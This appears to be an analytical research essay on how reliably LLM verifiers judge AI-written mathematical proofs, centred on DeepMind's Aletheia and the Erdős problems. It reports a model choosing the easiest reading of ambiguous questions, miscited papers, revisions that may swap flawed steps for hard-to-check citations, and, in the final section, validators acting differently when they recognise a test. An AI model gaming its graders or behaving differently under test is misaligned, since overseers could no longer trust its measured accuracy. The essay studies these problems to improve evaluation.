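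| Outcome | Problems | Share of the 200 gradeable answers |
|---|---|---|
| No answer returned | 488 | |
| Returned, fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Returned, technically correct only | 50 | 25% |
| Returned, meaningfully correct | 13 | 6.5% |
| Returned, graders could not decide | 12 | |

The two groups of correct answers add up to 63, or 31.5% of the 200.

Of the 13 meaningfully correct answers, four appear to be new. Two solve a problem completely (652 and 1051 in Bloom's list), and two solve one part of a multi-part problem (654 and 1040). The other nine problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia cited the published result for five of them, and for the other four it produced a solution that people later found in print or online. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of student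 exercises.

### A false-positive rate of about 21%, or more

If each of the 700 prompts counts as one answer, at most 637 answers were wrong, since 63 were technically correct. At least 137 of the wrong answers passed, so f is at least 21.5%. If only a solution to the intended problem counts as correct, 187 of at most 687 wrong answers passed, so f is at least 27%.

The 21.5% is close to the crude figure from the PhD-level exercises, even though precision fell from more than 82% there to 31.5% here. The base rate can account for that drop, since about half of the answers to the PhD-level exercises were correct on the same crude count, against 9% on the Erdős problems. An analyst who saw only the pass rate of 212 in 700 and applied the PhD-level figures, with t set to 1, would estimate that Aletheia had solved about 80 of the problems. That estimate would be fairly close to the graders' count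 of 63 technically correct answers, with 12 undecided, but six times the number of problems Aletheia solved as Erdős intended them.

The agreement may be partly luck. The reported limits allow an f of 18% on the PhD-level set, which would raise the estimate to 105. The Erdős run also used a substantially weaker base model than the one Google DeepMind had by January 2026, so the Generator and the Verifier may both have changed between the two tests.

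The larger problem is that a single prompt can produce several drafts. The Verifier may have read several for each problem, and only one of them had to pass. If its chance of accepting a wrong draft is f, and it reads k unrelated wrong drafts, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^k. A rate of 21.5% per problem therefore corresponds to an f of 4.7% with five drafts per problem, or 2.4% with ten. A test on a fixed collection of planted answers measures the rate per draft, but predicting how many wrong answers will reach the reviewers requires the rate per problem.

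Other uncertainties are smaller. Nobody graded the 488 problems without a returned answer, and any correct drafts among them would reduce the number of wrong ones and so raise f. Aletheia may never have produced a complete draft for some of these problems, which would also raise f. The human grades are also imperfect, particularly those from the quick first round. Five mathematicians graded the original answer to Erdős-1051, the best of the new results. Four accepted it, and the fifth rejected it because the model had justified an important step only by citing "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, and the team used the output of a different run in the paper.

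### Misstated problems with easy answers

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers proved the wrong thing. Tests on solved problems rarely reveal this failure, because whoever wrote the solution has usually noticed any flaw in the question. For example, one of the PhD-level exercises asks for the largest value of a parameter at which a certain formula holds, and the testers know its single definite answer. Nobody has checked most of Erdős's open questions in a comparable way.

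The paper sets out the case of Erdős-654 in full. Given n points in the plane with no four on a circle, the question is whether, when n is large, some point must always have close to n different distances to the others.

Aletheia answered no, with a short construction that puts half the points on the vertical axis, at heights ±3^k, and half on the horizontal axis, at positions ±2^k. Here k runs over the same m whole numbers from 10 upward on both axes, which gives n = 4m points. A circle meets a line at most twice, so any four points on one circle must include two from each axis. By the intersecting chords theorem, the product of the two heights would then equal the product of the two horizontal positions. But apart from their signs, one product is a power of 3 and the other is a power of 2, so they cannot be equal.

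A point on the vertical axis is equally far from 2^k and −2^k, so it has only m different distances to the 2m points on the horizontal axis. The other points on its own axis add at most 2m − 1, for a total of at most 3m − 1, which is less than three quarters of n. The same bound holds for points on the horizontal axis. No point comes close to n different distances, so the answer to the question as listed is no.

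The construction works only because so many points lie on two lines. In two earlier papers, one of them with János Pach, Erdős had posed a version that also forbids three points on a line, which rules the construction out. Aletheia mentioned this extra condition and tried to answer that version too, but its answer was wrong, so Feng and colleagues count the problem as partly solved. A validator given only the listed statement has no basis for rejecting the valid part of the proof, even though that part does little to settle the harder version.

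This answer made it into the 13 because it settles the question as the website stated it. The 50 others did not, and Feng and colleagues trace most of these failures to definitions. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but the testers had not given Aletheia those explanations, and it often chose another legitimate meaning of a technical term such as "convolution" or "completeness". Including the definitions in the prompt would probably have prevented many of these failures. Other problem statements had lost a condition in copying, and in Erdős-75, a question about infinite graphs, the faulty wording was Erdős's own. Aletheia's answer to Erdős-75 was correct and nontrivial, and the team learned only from outside experts that it addressed the wrong problem.

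Feng and colleagues add in the Aletheia paper that the model tends to interpret an ambiguous question in the way that is easiest to answer, even when an expert would see that this reading was not intended. Because real solutions are so rare, answers to a misread or faulty statement make up 79% of the technically correct answers, though only 7% of the 700 problems. A computer-checked proof would not help, because checking a formal proof does not establish that the formal statement captures the intended problem, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*.

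The Verifier was right about all 50 of these if its job was to check proofs, but a reader who wanted solutions to Erdős's problems would count them as 50 more false positives. Error rates from well-posed exercises would not predict these false positives. The answers still have some use because they expose statements that need repair, and the team plans to propose corrections.

### Open problems that were already solved

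Nine of the 13 problems were listed as "open" on Bloom's site but had already been solved. "Open" there means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and did not find one. It had already become public in October 2025 that "open" on the site did not always mean "unsolved", when OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten of the site's problems as already solved in the literature.

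Some of the solutions were already public but had gone unnoticed. The answer to Erdős-333 follows from a theorem that Erdős and Donald Newman had published before Erdős posed the question. Erdős-397 is nearly identical to a problem from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. A commenter on a problem-solving forum had called that test problem "too easy". A remark in a 1981 paper by Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai settles Erdős-1089, although they seem not to have known that they were answering one of his questions.

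For a test of the Verifier, these nine are in effect planted solved problems, though unintentionally so. When an answer cites a published theorem, the Verifier must confirm that the theorem exists and applies, which is very different from following a new argument. When Aletheia rediscovered a solution, training data may have helped both the Generator and the Verifier. Feng and colleagues searched the logs and found that Aletheia had not opened the known solutions to the four problems it rediscovered. It could still have remembered them from training, and for Erdős-1089 they think unconscious copying very likely, since the model repeatedly mentioned a sequel to the Bannai paper. Only two full solutions and two partial ones remain as evidence of how the Verifier treats correct proofs that were new, and one of the full solutions, to Erdős-652, follows immediately from published results.

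Finding out whether the solutions were new took longer than checking the proofs. The team's count of new solutions fell from nine to four because earlier work turned up in the literature, not because of mathematical errors. The last change came after publication, when Wouter van Doorn, a contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that Aletheia's construction for Erdős-935 matched one he had posted in November 2025 on the page of a different problem. The Aletheia paper, dated six days after that correction, still lists 935 among the new solutions in one sentence, alongside a total of four that no longer matches the list.

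### Answers chosen by the validator itself

Planted answers usually come from models that had no access to the validator's verdicts. Aletheia, however, discards or rewrites every draft its Verifier rejects, so the wrong answers that remain are the ones whose flaws the Verifier did not detect.

How much this matters depends on why the Verifier misses errors. Suppose it accepts 5% of wrong drafts, and Aletheia can write up to ten unrelated drafts for a problem it cannot solve. By the formula above, a wrong answer gets through on 40% of such problems. If the misses are random, running the same Verifier again on the accepted answers would remove 95% of the wrong ones. But if 5% of wrong drafts contain a kind of error the Verifier never detects, every accepted wrong answer contains one, and a second run would remove none. Real validators presumably fall in between. Extra iterations removed few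 of the wrong answers that Stanford's o3 pipeline accepted, which suggests that many misses are persistent.

Revision could make matters worse than ten fresh drafts would, because a Reviser that receives a complaint about one step may replace the step with something harder to check, such as a citation, instead of repairing it. Feng and colleagues report that models with web search invent fewer papers but still misquote real ones to support a claimed solution. One answer credited a "classical result" about prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos, which exists but does not contain that result.

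Even the 13 best answers contain errors that the Verifier missed. The solution to Erdős-652 cites a theorem that the graders could not find and uses the wrong exponents from a similar one, though the argument works once the exponents are corrected. The answers to 654 and 1040 each treat a further question incorrectly, and the answer to 591 adds a claim with an invalid argument. These cases show that the Verifier misses substantial errors, but not that revision produced them.

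Testing for that would require people to grade first drafts as well as final answers, then compare how often the Verifier accepts wrong ones of each kind. The main text of the Aletheia paper has no such comparison. The nearest evidence is a warning in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), a study of proof-writing pipelines built from commercially available models. It recommends treating a gap between an automatic grader's scores and human scores as a possible sign that the pipeline has shaped its answers to satisfy a grader. The study's automatic grader agrees closely with people overall (a correlation of 0.93) but can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. None of this measures the size of the effect for Aletheia, but its direction is fairly clear. An f measured on independently written answers will tend to be too low for answers that have been through the loop.

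### The case for a filter with low precision

The Verifier was still useful. Feng and colleagues say they could not have evaluated answers to all 700 problems, and the Verifier reduced the number to 212. Human graders had essentially finished the first round by 21 December, less than two weeks after the run ended. Reading 200 answers to find 13 good ones is tedious but feasible. In a comment quoted by InfoQ (2026), Google DeepMind's researchers call reliability the main obstacle to wider use of AI in research mathematics. They suspect that many mathematicians would accept a system that solves fewer problems if its answers were more often right.

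The Verifier also helps to produce correct answers. Deep Think without Aletheia's loop, using the same base model and about twice the computation, solved 8 of the 13 problems. This comparison somewhat favors Aletheia, because the 13 include only problems that Aletheia solved, and Deep Think may have solved others that Aletheia missed. But Aletheia also did better on both sets of solved problems, which were not selected this way.

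How much reviewing the filter saved depends on t, the share of correct answers the Verifier accepted, which can't be determined from the run. Picking 212 of the 700 answers at random would catch about 30% of the correct ones, so the Verifier improves on chance only if t is above 30%. If it accepted every correct answer, reviewers found them 3.3 times as fast as they would have by reading at random. If t was 60%, they found them about twice as fast. By early 2026, other language models had solved at least six Erdős problems that are not among Aletheia's 13. Most or all of these were presumably still on the list in early December. The Generator may never have found proofs for them, or the Verifier may have rejected proofs it did find.

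If the testers kept the last draft for each of the 488 unanswered problems, grading a random sample of 50 would narrow down t. If t is 80%, about 16 of the 488 drafts are technically correct, and the sample would contain one or two of them. If t is 30%, about 147 are correct, and the sample would contain about 15.

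## How judges do on problems they can and cannot solve

Grading Aletheia's rejected drafts would show how often its Verifier turns down correct proofs, but not why. Experiments on problems with known answers are better for finding causes because testers can vary one thing at a time, such as the difficulty of the problem or the model that wrote the answer, and measure the effect on t and f. Researchers usually call the models in these experiments judges or verifiers. Those that grade without a reference answer are validators in the sense used here. None of the experiments below includes an open problem, so they can suggest why t and f might change on open problems but cannot measure the change.

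A judge that can solve a planted problem may grade an answer by comparing it with its own, but on an open problem it usually has to find the flaw in the argument. If it grades most planted answers by comparison, its error rates on them may be a poor measure of how well it finds flaws.

### Questions the judge got wrong itself

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can grade answers to questions that it cannot answer. Six models answered 200 questions, 160 of them new questions on business and finance and 40 from the mathematics and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, an older chatbot test. Three analysts graded each answer against a correct solution. The team removed answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, which left 1,036. Five of the six models then judged these answers. Since the judges had also answered the questions, the team could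 separate each judge's verdicts on questions it had got right from those on questions it had got wrong.

The table shows the judges' agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Judge | No reference, questions it got right | No reference, questions it got wrong | Human-written reference, questions it got wrong |
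|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.55 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges agreed with the analysts much less on questions the judges themselves had got wrong than on those they had got right. The fifth, Yi, had low agreement with the analysts on both.

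Krumdick and colleagues report kappa, but not t and f, for each kind of question. Kappa can fall when correct answers become rarer, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. A judge with t at 0.80 and f at 0.30 has a kappa of 0.50 when 60% of the answers are correct, but 0.24 when only 10% are. Many of the other models presumably also fail the questions that GPT-4o fails, so part of the drop in kappa probably comes from the lower share of correct answers.

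The last column is better evidence because the judges graded the same answers again, this time with a correct solution in the prompt. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa rose from 0.21 to 0.67, and the base rate cannot explain this because the answers had not changed. On questions it had got right, its kappa rose much less, from 0.46 to 0.59. Giving GPT-4o its own answer as the reference hardly helped on the questions it had got wrong (from 0.21 to 0.24).

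Judges did worse with a wrong reference solution than with none. When the team edited the human solutions to end in a wrong answer, the judges rejected a large share of the correct answers. A solution to an unrelated question did not have this effect. Judges therefore seem to grade by comparing answers with a reference when they have one, and a judge that has worked out a wrong answer of its own would probably reject correct answers in the same way.

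Krumdick and colleagues recommend giving the judge a reference that a person has checked. For an open problem nobody can do that.

### Harder problems

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured t and f separately. Fifteen models, GPT-4o and 14 open ones of up to 72 billion parameters, each made 64 attempts at each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. A problem counted as hard if few of these attempts succeeded. Each model then judged a sample of all 15 models' answers without seeing the answer key. Where possible, the sample contained four correct and four wrong answers from each model to each problem.

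As problems became harder, t fell steadily in all three subjects, while f showed no clear trend. These judges became worse at recognizing correct answers but did not become more lenient.

Zhou and colleagues read the judges' reasoning and found that the judges tended to write their own solution and compare it with the candidate's. A separate model then checked this reasoning for solving mistakes and found one in 39.1% of the cases where judges had rejected a correct answer to a hard problem. Judges' mistakes in their own solutions are therefore a large cause of the lower t, but about 60% of the wrong rejections must have another explanation, unless the separate model missed many mistakes.

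The test also suited judging by comparison. An answer counted as correct if its final result matched the key, whatever the reasoning, and many of the questions were multiple-choice. A proof has no final result to check against a key, so failing to solve the problem could affect a judge of proofs quite differently.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine sets of tasks and also concluded that tasks that are easy to solve tend to be easy to verify. Their evidence is weaker because it uses plain accuracy, which depends on the share of answers that are correct. A judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones is 86% accurate on a task where models get 90% of answers right, and 58% accurate where they get 20% right. Judges would therefore appear more accurate on easier tasks even if difficulty had no effect on t or f.

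Their comparison between kinds of task is more useful. Judges helped most on Sudoku, school-level mathematics and 3SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Sudoku and 3SAT solutions take a lot of work to find but little to check. Judges helped less on tests of factual and specialist knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. So how much a judge's inability to solve a problem matters depends on whether there is a way to check the answer that is simpler than solving the problem.

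### Wrong answers from stronger models

The model that wrote the answer affected f much more than the difficulty of the problem did. In mathematics, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much better solver. Harder problems cannot easily explain this rise in f, since the comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern. Stronger answer models also raised t slightly, though it was mostly above 70% already.

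Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise in f to differences between the mistakes weak and strong models make. Weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips. A strong model may overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, so its solution reads like a correct one.

Testers who plant wrong answers from a weak model can therefore greatly overestimate how many problems a stronger model solved. Suppose they measure an f of 32% on Llama's answers and a t of 95%, then run the judge on a batch of only wrong answers from Qwen3-32B. The judge passes 83% of the batch, so the corrected estimate is (0.83 − 0.32)/(0.95 − 0.32), or 81% solved, when the model solved nothing. This pairing is extreme, but people tend to try their strongest models on open problems. The Stanford pipeline likewise accepted far more of o3-pro's wrong answers than of GPT-4o's.

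Faulty answer keys may explain some of the measured rise, since the key is more likely to be wrong when a strong model disagrees with it than when a weak one does. Zhou and colleagues tried to catch correct answers that their software had failed to match with the key, but that does not correct errors in the key itself. Still, faulty keys probably do not explain most of a rise from 32% to 83%.

Lu and colleagues found that the better a judge was at solving problems, the more wrong answers it accepted from itself and from models in its own family, such as other sizes of Qwen3. For answers from other families, better solvers had a slightly lower f. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose written solutions resembled their own. Two strong models may write similar solutions just because both are often right, so the effects of similarity and strength are hard to separate here.

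Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain so little from judging themselves because they already check their work while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A model that checks as it solves has already removed the mistakes it can detect, so it finds few of the rest when it judges the solution afterward. Aletheia could have this problem too, since Gemini both writes and checks its solutions.

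### Recent olympiad proofs

Most of those tests mark only the final answer, but open problems in mathematics usually require a proof. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 judges on full written solutions. They took 80 problems from ten olympiads and similar contests, mostly from 2024 or later, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them step by step. Specialists, most with graduate training in mathematics, then spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, depended on an earlier mistake, or relied on a result the solution had not properly justified.

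Some judges that did well on ProcessBench, an older test of the same skill, did badly here. The task was to find the first wrong step or report that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a judge cannot score well by always giving the same verdict. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3. Llama 3.3 70B, a general model, fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

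In a second task, the judges had to mark every step as correct or wrong. Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary average A and the harmonic mean H of t and 1 − f. For the judges in this table, t is the larger of the two rates, so t = A + √(A(A − H)) and 1 − f = A − √(A(A − H)).

| Judge | Correct steps accepted (t) | Wrong steps accepted (f) | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 4.1 |
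| o3 | 95% | 38% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% | 1.1 |

GPT-5 had the best scores overall. Its rates are either 94% and 21% or 79% and 6%, and the first pair fits the other judges' pattern better.

The weak judges accepted nearly everything. They were also, roughly, the models that are worst at solving hard problems, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some minimum solving ability before it can verify at all. One of Gemini's solutions included the claim that two expressions were equal in general, but showed this for only a single value. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step without comment.

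Zhou and colleagues found the opposite. With short answers, judges that could not solve the problem tended to reject correct answers, which lowered t. With proofs, the weaker judges accepted wrong steps, which raised f. A plausible explanation is that a judge with a wrong final answer rejects answers that differ from it, whereas a judge reading a proof has no answer to compare and accepts a step unless something looks wrong. However, Zhou and colleagues compared easy problems with hard ones, while Pandit and colleagues compared weak judges with strong ones on the same problems.

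Difficulty alone cannot explain why judges do worse on the new test than on ProcessBench. ProcessBench had easier problems on average, but it also used weaker models to write the solutions and had looser marking of unsupported steps. Only about a tenth of its questions were open-ended, compared with 78.5% in the new test. Which model wrote the solution clearly mattered. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, made the mistakes that were easiest to catch. Gemini's were the hardest to catch, both for GPT-5 and for Gemini itself, even though GPT-5 was the better solver. Specialists marked these solutions by hand, so errors in an automatic answer key cannot explain that result.

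### Answers the judge remembers

A judge may also compare an answer with one it remembers. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this by giving judges false reference answers. They took factual questions from four public collections and replaced the correct reference with a different name or term. In one example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or a person picked at random from the answers to other questions. The judge then graded one answer that matched the new reference and one that matched the old. It was told to grade by the reference, so it should have accepted the first and rejected the second.

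Many judges could not do this reliably, even though the task is little more than matching words. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with random replacements. The judges lost the most accuracy by rejecting answers that agreed with the reference in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues instead replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly changed. The judges could evidently follow the instructions as long as the reference did not contradict their own answers.

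Accuracy dropped more when the judge was likely to have learned the fact firmly. The drop was larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly, such as who currently holds a record. It was also larger when the false answer substituted for the true one was a famous person rather than an obscure one. A judge has probably learned that Queen Elizabeth II was not a goalkeeper, but may have no strong association with a little-known name.

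Telling GPT-4o more firmly to use the reference reduced its accuracy loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, which left its accuracy below 34%. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%, so GPT-4o must also have accepted many answers that contradicted the reference.

Overruling an absurd reference may be sensible in ordinary grading, and Krumdick and colleagues saw a few judges correctly overrule a wrong reference. But in a validator test, the concern is that the verdict may come from the judge's memory. If memory can override an answer printed in the prompt, it can presumably also decide the verdict when the prompt contains no reference.

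Planting well-known solved problems could distort a validator's measured rates in two ways. If the question has a short answer, a validator that has memorized it will easily accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, so both rates will look better than they would on open problems. If the task is to prove a famous theorem, a wrong proof still ends in the familiar statement, and a validator that mainly checks the conclusion may accept it, which would raise f on the planted items. Lee and colleagues tested only factual questions, so the second distortion is a conjecture.

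Lee and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges often followed a wrong reference. Differences in the questions and references may explain this. Krumdick and colleagues used finance questions that mostly required a calculation, and their false references came with full worked solutions, while Lee and colleagues asked for facts that a model can recall. A judge may give up an answer it has calculated more readily than one it remembers. If so, a planted problem that the judge solves by calculation is not equivalent to one whose answer it remembers, even if it would answer both correctly.

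### Telling difficulty from familiarity

Planted problems are probably easier and more familiar than open ones, and most of these experiments cannot separate the two effects. Krumdick and colleagues divided questions by whether the judge had answered them correctly, without distinguishing remembered answers from derived ones. Zhou and colleagues used published test questions and called a problem easy if models often solved it. An intricate problem whose solution is widely available online would therefore count as easy, so the trend they found with difficulty may partly reflect familiarity.

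The AIME, a demanding American high-school mathematics contest, was an outlier in the data of Lu and colleagues, who suggest that some models may have seen similar problems in training. Pandit and colleagues chose recent, mostly open-ended questions so that a remembered answer would help little, but they changed the difficulty and the answer models at the same time.

Two of the studies come closer to isolating one factor. The test with swapped references varies familiarity while keeping the reasoning trivial, and it shows that memory alone can change verdicts a great deal. Lu and colleagues generated their own Sudoku, 3SAT and matrix multiplication tasks, so the judges are unlikely to have seen those instances. They could have varied the size of a grid or a matrix and measured t and f at each size, which would show the effect of difficulty with little influence from memory. But the results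 would apply to puzzles and arithmetic, which are very different from research mathematics.

For mathematics, testers could vary difficulty and publication independently. They would need easy and hard problems with widely published solutions, and newly written problems of matching difficulty. The same models should produce the wrong answers to all of them. If t and f depended on difficulty but not on publication, testers could worry less about memory and focus on finding harder planted problems. Experts would have to rate the difficulty, because the share of models that solve a problem also depends on whether they have seen it.

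### Extending a trend to open problems

Even if testers had measured difficulty perfectly, they would still have to extend the trend beyond solved problems. Suppose f is 10%, 12%, 14% and 16% on four groups of solved problems, from easiest to hardest. Testers who used 18% for open problems would be assuming that the same trend continues.

But the corrected estimate is very sensitive to f. If the validator accepts 20% of the answers to open problems and t is 60%, the estimated share solved is 9.1% when f is 16%, 4.8% when f is 18%, and zero when f is 20%. The solved data can't justify a guess of f precise enough to distinguish these cases.

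It is also unclear how far along the line the open problems lie. On the scale Zhou and colleagues use, any problem that none of the 15 models can solve has a difficulty score of zero, whether it is a solved problem slightly too hard for them or an open problem like the Riemann hypothesis. Their detailed analysis of hard problems covers those on which 10% to 30% of attempts succeed, so it leaves out the range where the open problems would fall.

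Measuring t faces a further obstacle because it requires correct answers. Models produce fewer of these as problems become harder, and a model that scores zero produces none. Testers could substitute proofs written by people, but a specialist's published proof may be much easier to recognize as correct than a correct proof in a model's style. That alone might make the measured t too high.

Finally, the trend may change because the judge starts working differently. On a moderately hard problem, a judge may write a wrong solution and reject a correct answer that disagrees with it. On a problem where it cannot produce a plausible solution, it has nothing to compare the answer with, and its errors may follow a different pattern. The relationship can even reverse. On Zhou and colleagues' hard reasoning questions, the judges' average of t and 1 − f was below one half, which means that they accepted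 wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. With a validator like that, a higher pass rate would indicate fewer solved problems.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) partly addresses uneven judges with a method that can divide the answers into groups and use a separate t and f for each. This works better than one pair of rates when a test set mixes easy and hard problems. Like sorting seeded software errors by difficulty, it does not help with open problems, because they have no labelled answers.

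### Whether stronger judges close the gap

Results from stronger judges are the best reason for optimism. On the olympiad solutions, f for single steps was about 90% for Llama 3.3 70B and at most 21% for GPT-5. When a whole solution counted as accepted only if every step passed, GPT-5's f was at most 14%. On the science questions, false references cut GPT-4o's accuracy almost in half but lowered GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Size doesn't seem to explain this, since larger models were not consistently better in that test. Reasoning may help, because the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering fell only to 85.2%, while the ordinary version fell to 49.3%.

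Longer reasoning helped on the olympiad solutions too. On the step-marking task, again scored by the harmonic mean, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B improved from 61 to 75 between its lowest and highest reasoning settings. Taking a majority vote among many quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped, so its misses were probably persistent rather than random.

Pandit and colleagues also argue that judges need not be as capable as the models they check. When GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each judged the steps in their own solutions, the share they judged accurately was larger than the share they had written correctly. This is better evidence than the UQ paper's comparison of judging with answering, because it has a natural baseline. A judge that approved every step would agree with the specialists on the share of steps that were correct, so a judge can beat that share only by rejecting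 more wrong steps than correct ones. But it could do so and still miss most of the mistakes.

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from older models. Zhou and colleagues found that judging improved steadily with a judge's solving ability on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at a balanced accuracy of about 65%, so t exceeded f by only about 0.30, and on hard problems in the other two subjects it hardly improved. As a judge, GPT-4o was little more useful than the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B on very hard problems or on answers from strong models. These judges are much weaker than GPT-5, and problems that were hard for them may be routine for newer models, so it would be wrong to treat 65% as a ceiling.

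A more lasting difficulty is that the answer models improve along with the judges, leaving fewer obvious mistakes for the judge to catch. If the best available judge belongs to the same family as the answer model, the results of Lu and colleagues suggest that f may rise as the family improves. Testers can reduce this effect by using a judge from another company, though this sometimes means using the second-best one.

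Accuracy on planted problems can also transfer less well for a better judge. In an invented example, 2% of the answers to open problems are correct and t is 80% throughout. An old judge has an f of 20% on planted items and 30% on open problems, so testers expect a precision of 7.5% and get 5.2%. A new judge has an f of 2% on planted items and 10% on open problems, so they expect 45% and get 14%. The new judge is far more useful, but the planted items overstate its precision by much more. This could well happen in practice, because a stronger model is likely to master the planted problems before the open ones.

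The remaining option is to have experts label some of the open answers and use those labels to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

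## When the examinee can tell which items are planted

A validator may also treat planted and open problems differently because it can tell them apart, either from signs that an item is a test or from knowing that a problem is unsolved.

### Two effects on the error rates

A validator's verdicts on planted problems change when it can tell they are tests. Suppose it normally accepts 20% of wrong answers, but only 5% when it recognizes a test, perhaps because it then checks each step more carefully. If it recognizes 6% of the planted problems, the testers measure an f of 19.1%, which is close to the normal rate. If it recognizes 80% of them, they measure 8% and will greatly overestimate how many open problems a model solved. The size of the error depends on how often the validator recognizes a test and how much its behavior then changes.

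A validator's error rates on planted problems may not transfer if it can tell those problems from the open ones. But open problems can look like exam questions too. If all the items do, the validator may take extra care with every one, and its error rates still transfer.

Knowing that a problem is unsolved changes the verdicts on open problems instead. Suppose a validator recognizes a share q of the open problems as unsolved and rejects every claimed solution to them, and that correct answers are equally common among the problems it recognizes and the rest. Then t, f and the pass rate on open problems are all multiplied by 1 − q. Precision stays the same because the ratio of t to f does, but the corrected estimate falls quickly. In the earlier example, with t at 0.80, f at 0.10 and 2% correct answers, the estimate reaches zero when q is 12% and −6% when q is 50%.

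A more sensible validator would read the proof but require stronger evidence for a surprising claim. In a simple model, it gives each answer a score, and the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for wrong answers and 2 for correct ones. The validator accepts an answer if, given the score, the answer is more likely to be correct than wrong. If it assumes that half of all answers are correct, it accepts scores above 1, so t is 84% and f is 16%. If it assumes that 2% are correct, it accepts only scores above 2.95, so t falls to 17% and f to 0.16%.

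When 2% of the answers are correct, this caution raises precision from 10% to 69% but also discards most of the correct answers. If the testers measured t and f on planted problems that did not look unsolved, their corrected estimate is −23%.

### Declared and blind tests in forensic laboratories

Forensic laboratories have long used declared proficiency tests, in which analysts know that a sample is a test. In a blind test, the sample is disguised as evidence from an ordinary case. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, an article in the Houston Law Review, argues for using blind tests to measure the error rates that American courts are supposed to consider before they admit scientific evidence.

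The Houston Forensic Science Center began blind testing in 2015. In the program described in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), staff from a separate quality division invent a case, prepare a sample whose contents they know, and submit it through the police property room as a police officer would. Analysts had completed 901 such cases by the end of 2018. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were taking part in a blind second examination. Of the other 861, analysts recognized 51 as tests, or 5.9%.

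| Section | Completed | Spotted | Share spotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 | 3.4% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 10.9% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 0.9% |
| Fingerprint processing | 34 | 3 | 8.8% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| Biology, digital forensics, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |

Many of the clues had little to do with the analysis. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer. A crowbar had fingerprints in places where nobody would normally hold one. Two drug analysts who worked near each other noticed that their samples gave almost identical spectra. One firearms examiner guessed correctly because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before.

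The laboratory gave analysts a gift card for correctly guessing that a case was a test and took a dollar for a wrong guess. The quality division used their reasons to make later tests harder to recognize. The 5.9% may still be too low, since analysts could have had suspicions they didn't report. Because the penalty was so small, some correct guesses may also have been luck. Measuring how well analysts could tell tests from real cases would require knowing how many real cases they wrongly suspected.

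Houston's figures can't show whether spotting a test changed the error rate, because all 901 results were satisfactory. The few unexpected results came from mistakes in preparing the samples. One analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample meant to contain only cocaine, because the quality division had contaminated it. The tester's label was wrong, as are some answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

An older national study, from 1977 and cited by Hundl and colleagues, did find a difference. It sent laboratories both declared samples and blind ones that resembled routine submissions. The results suggested that laboratories produced both false positives and false negatives more often on the blind samples, so the declared tests had overstated their accuracy. If a validator showed the same pattern, its t would be lower and its f higher on open problems than on planted ones.

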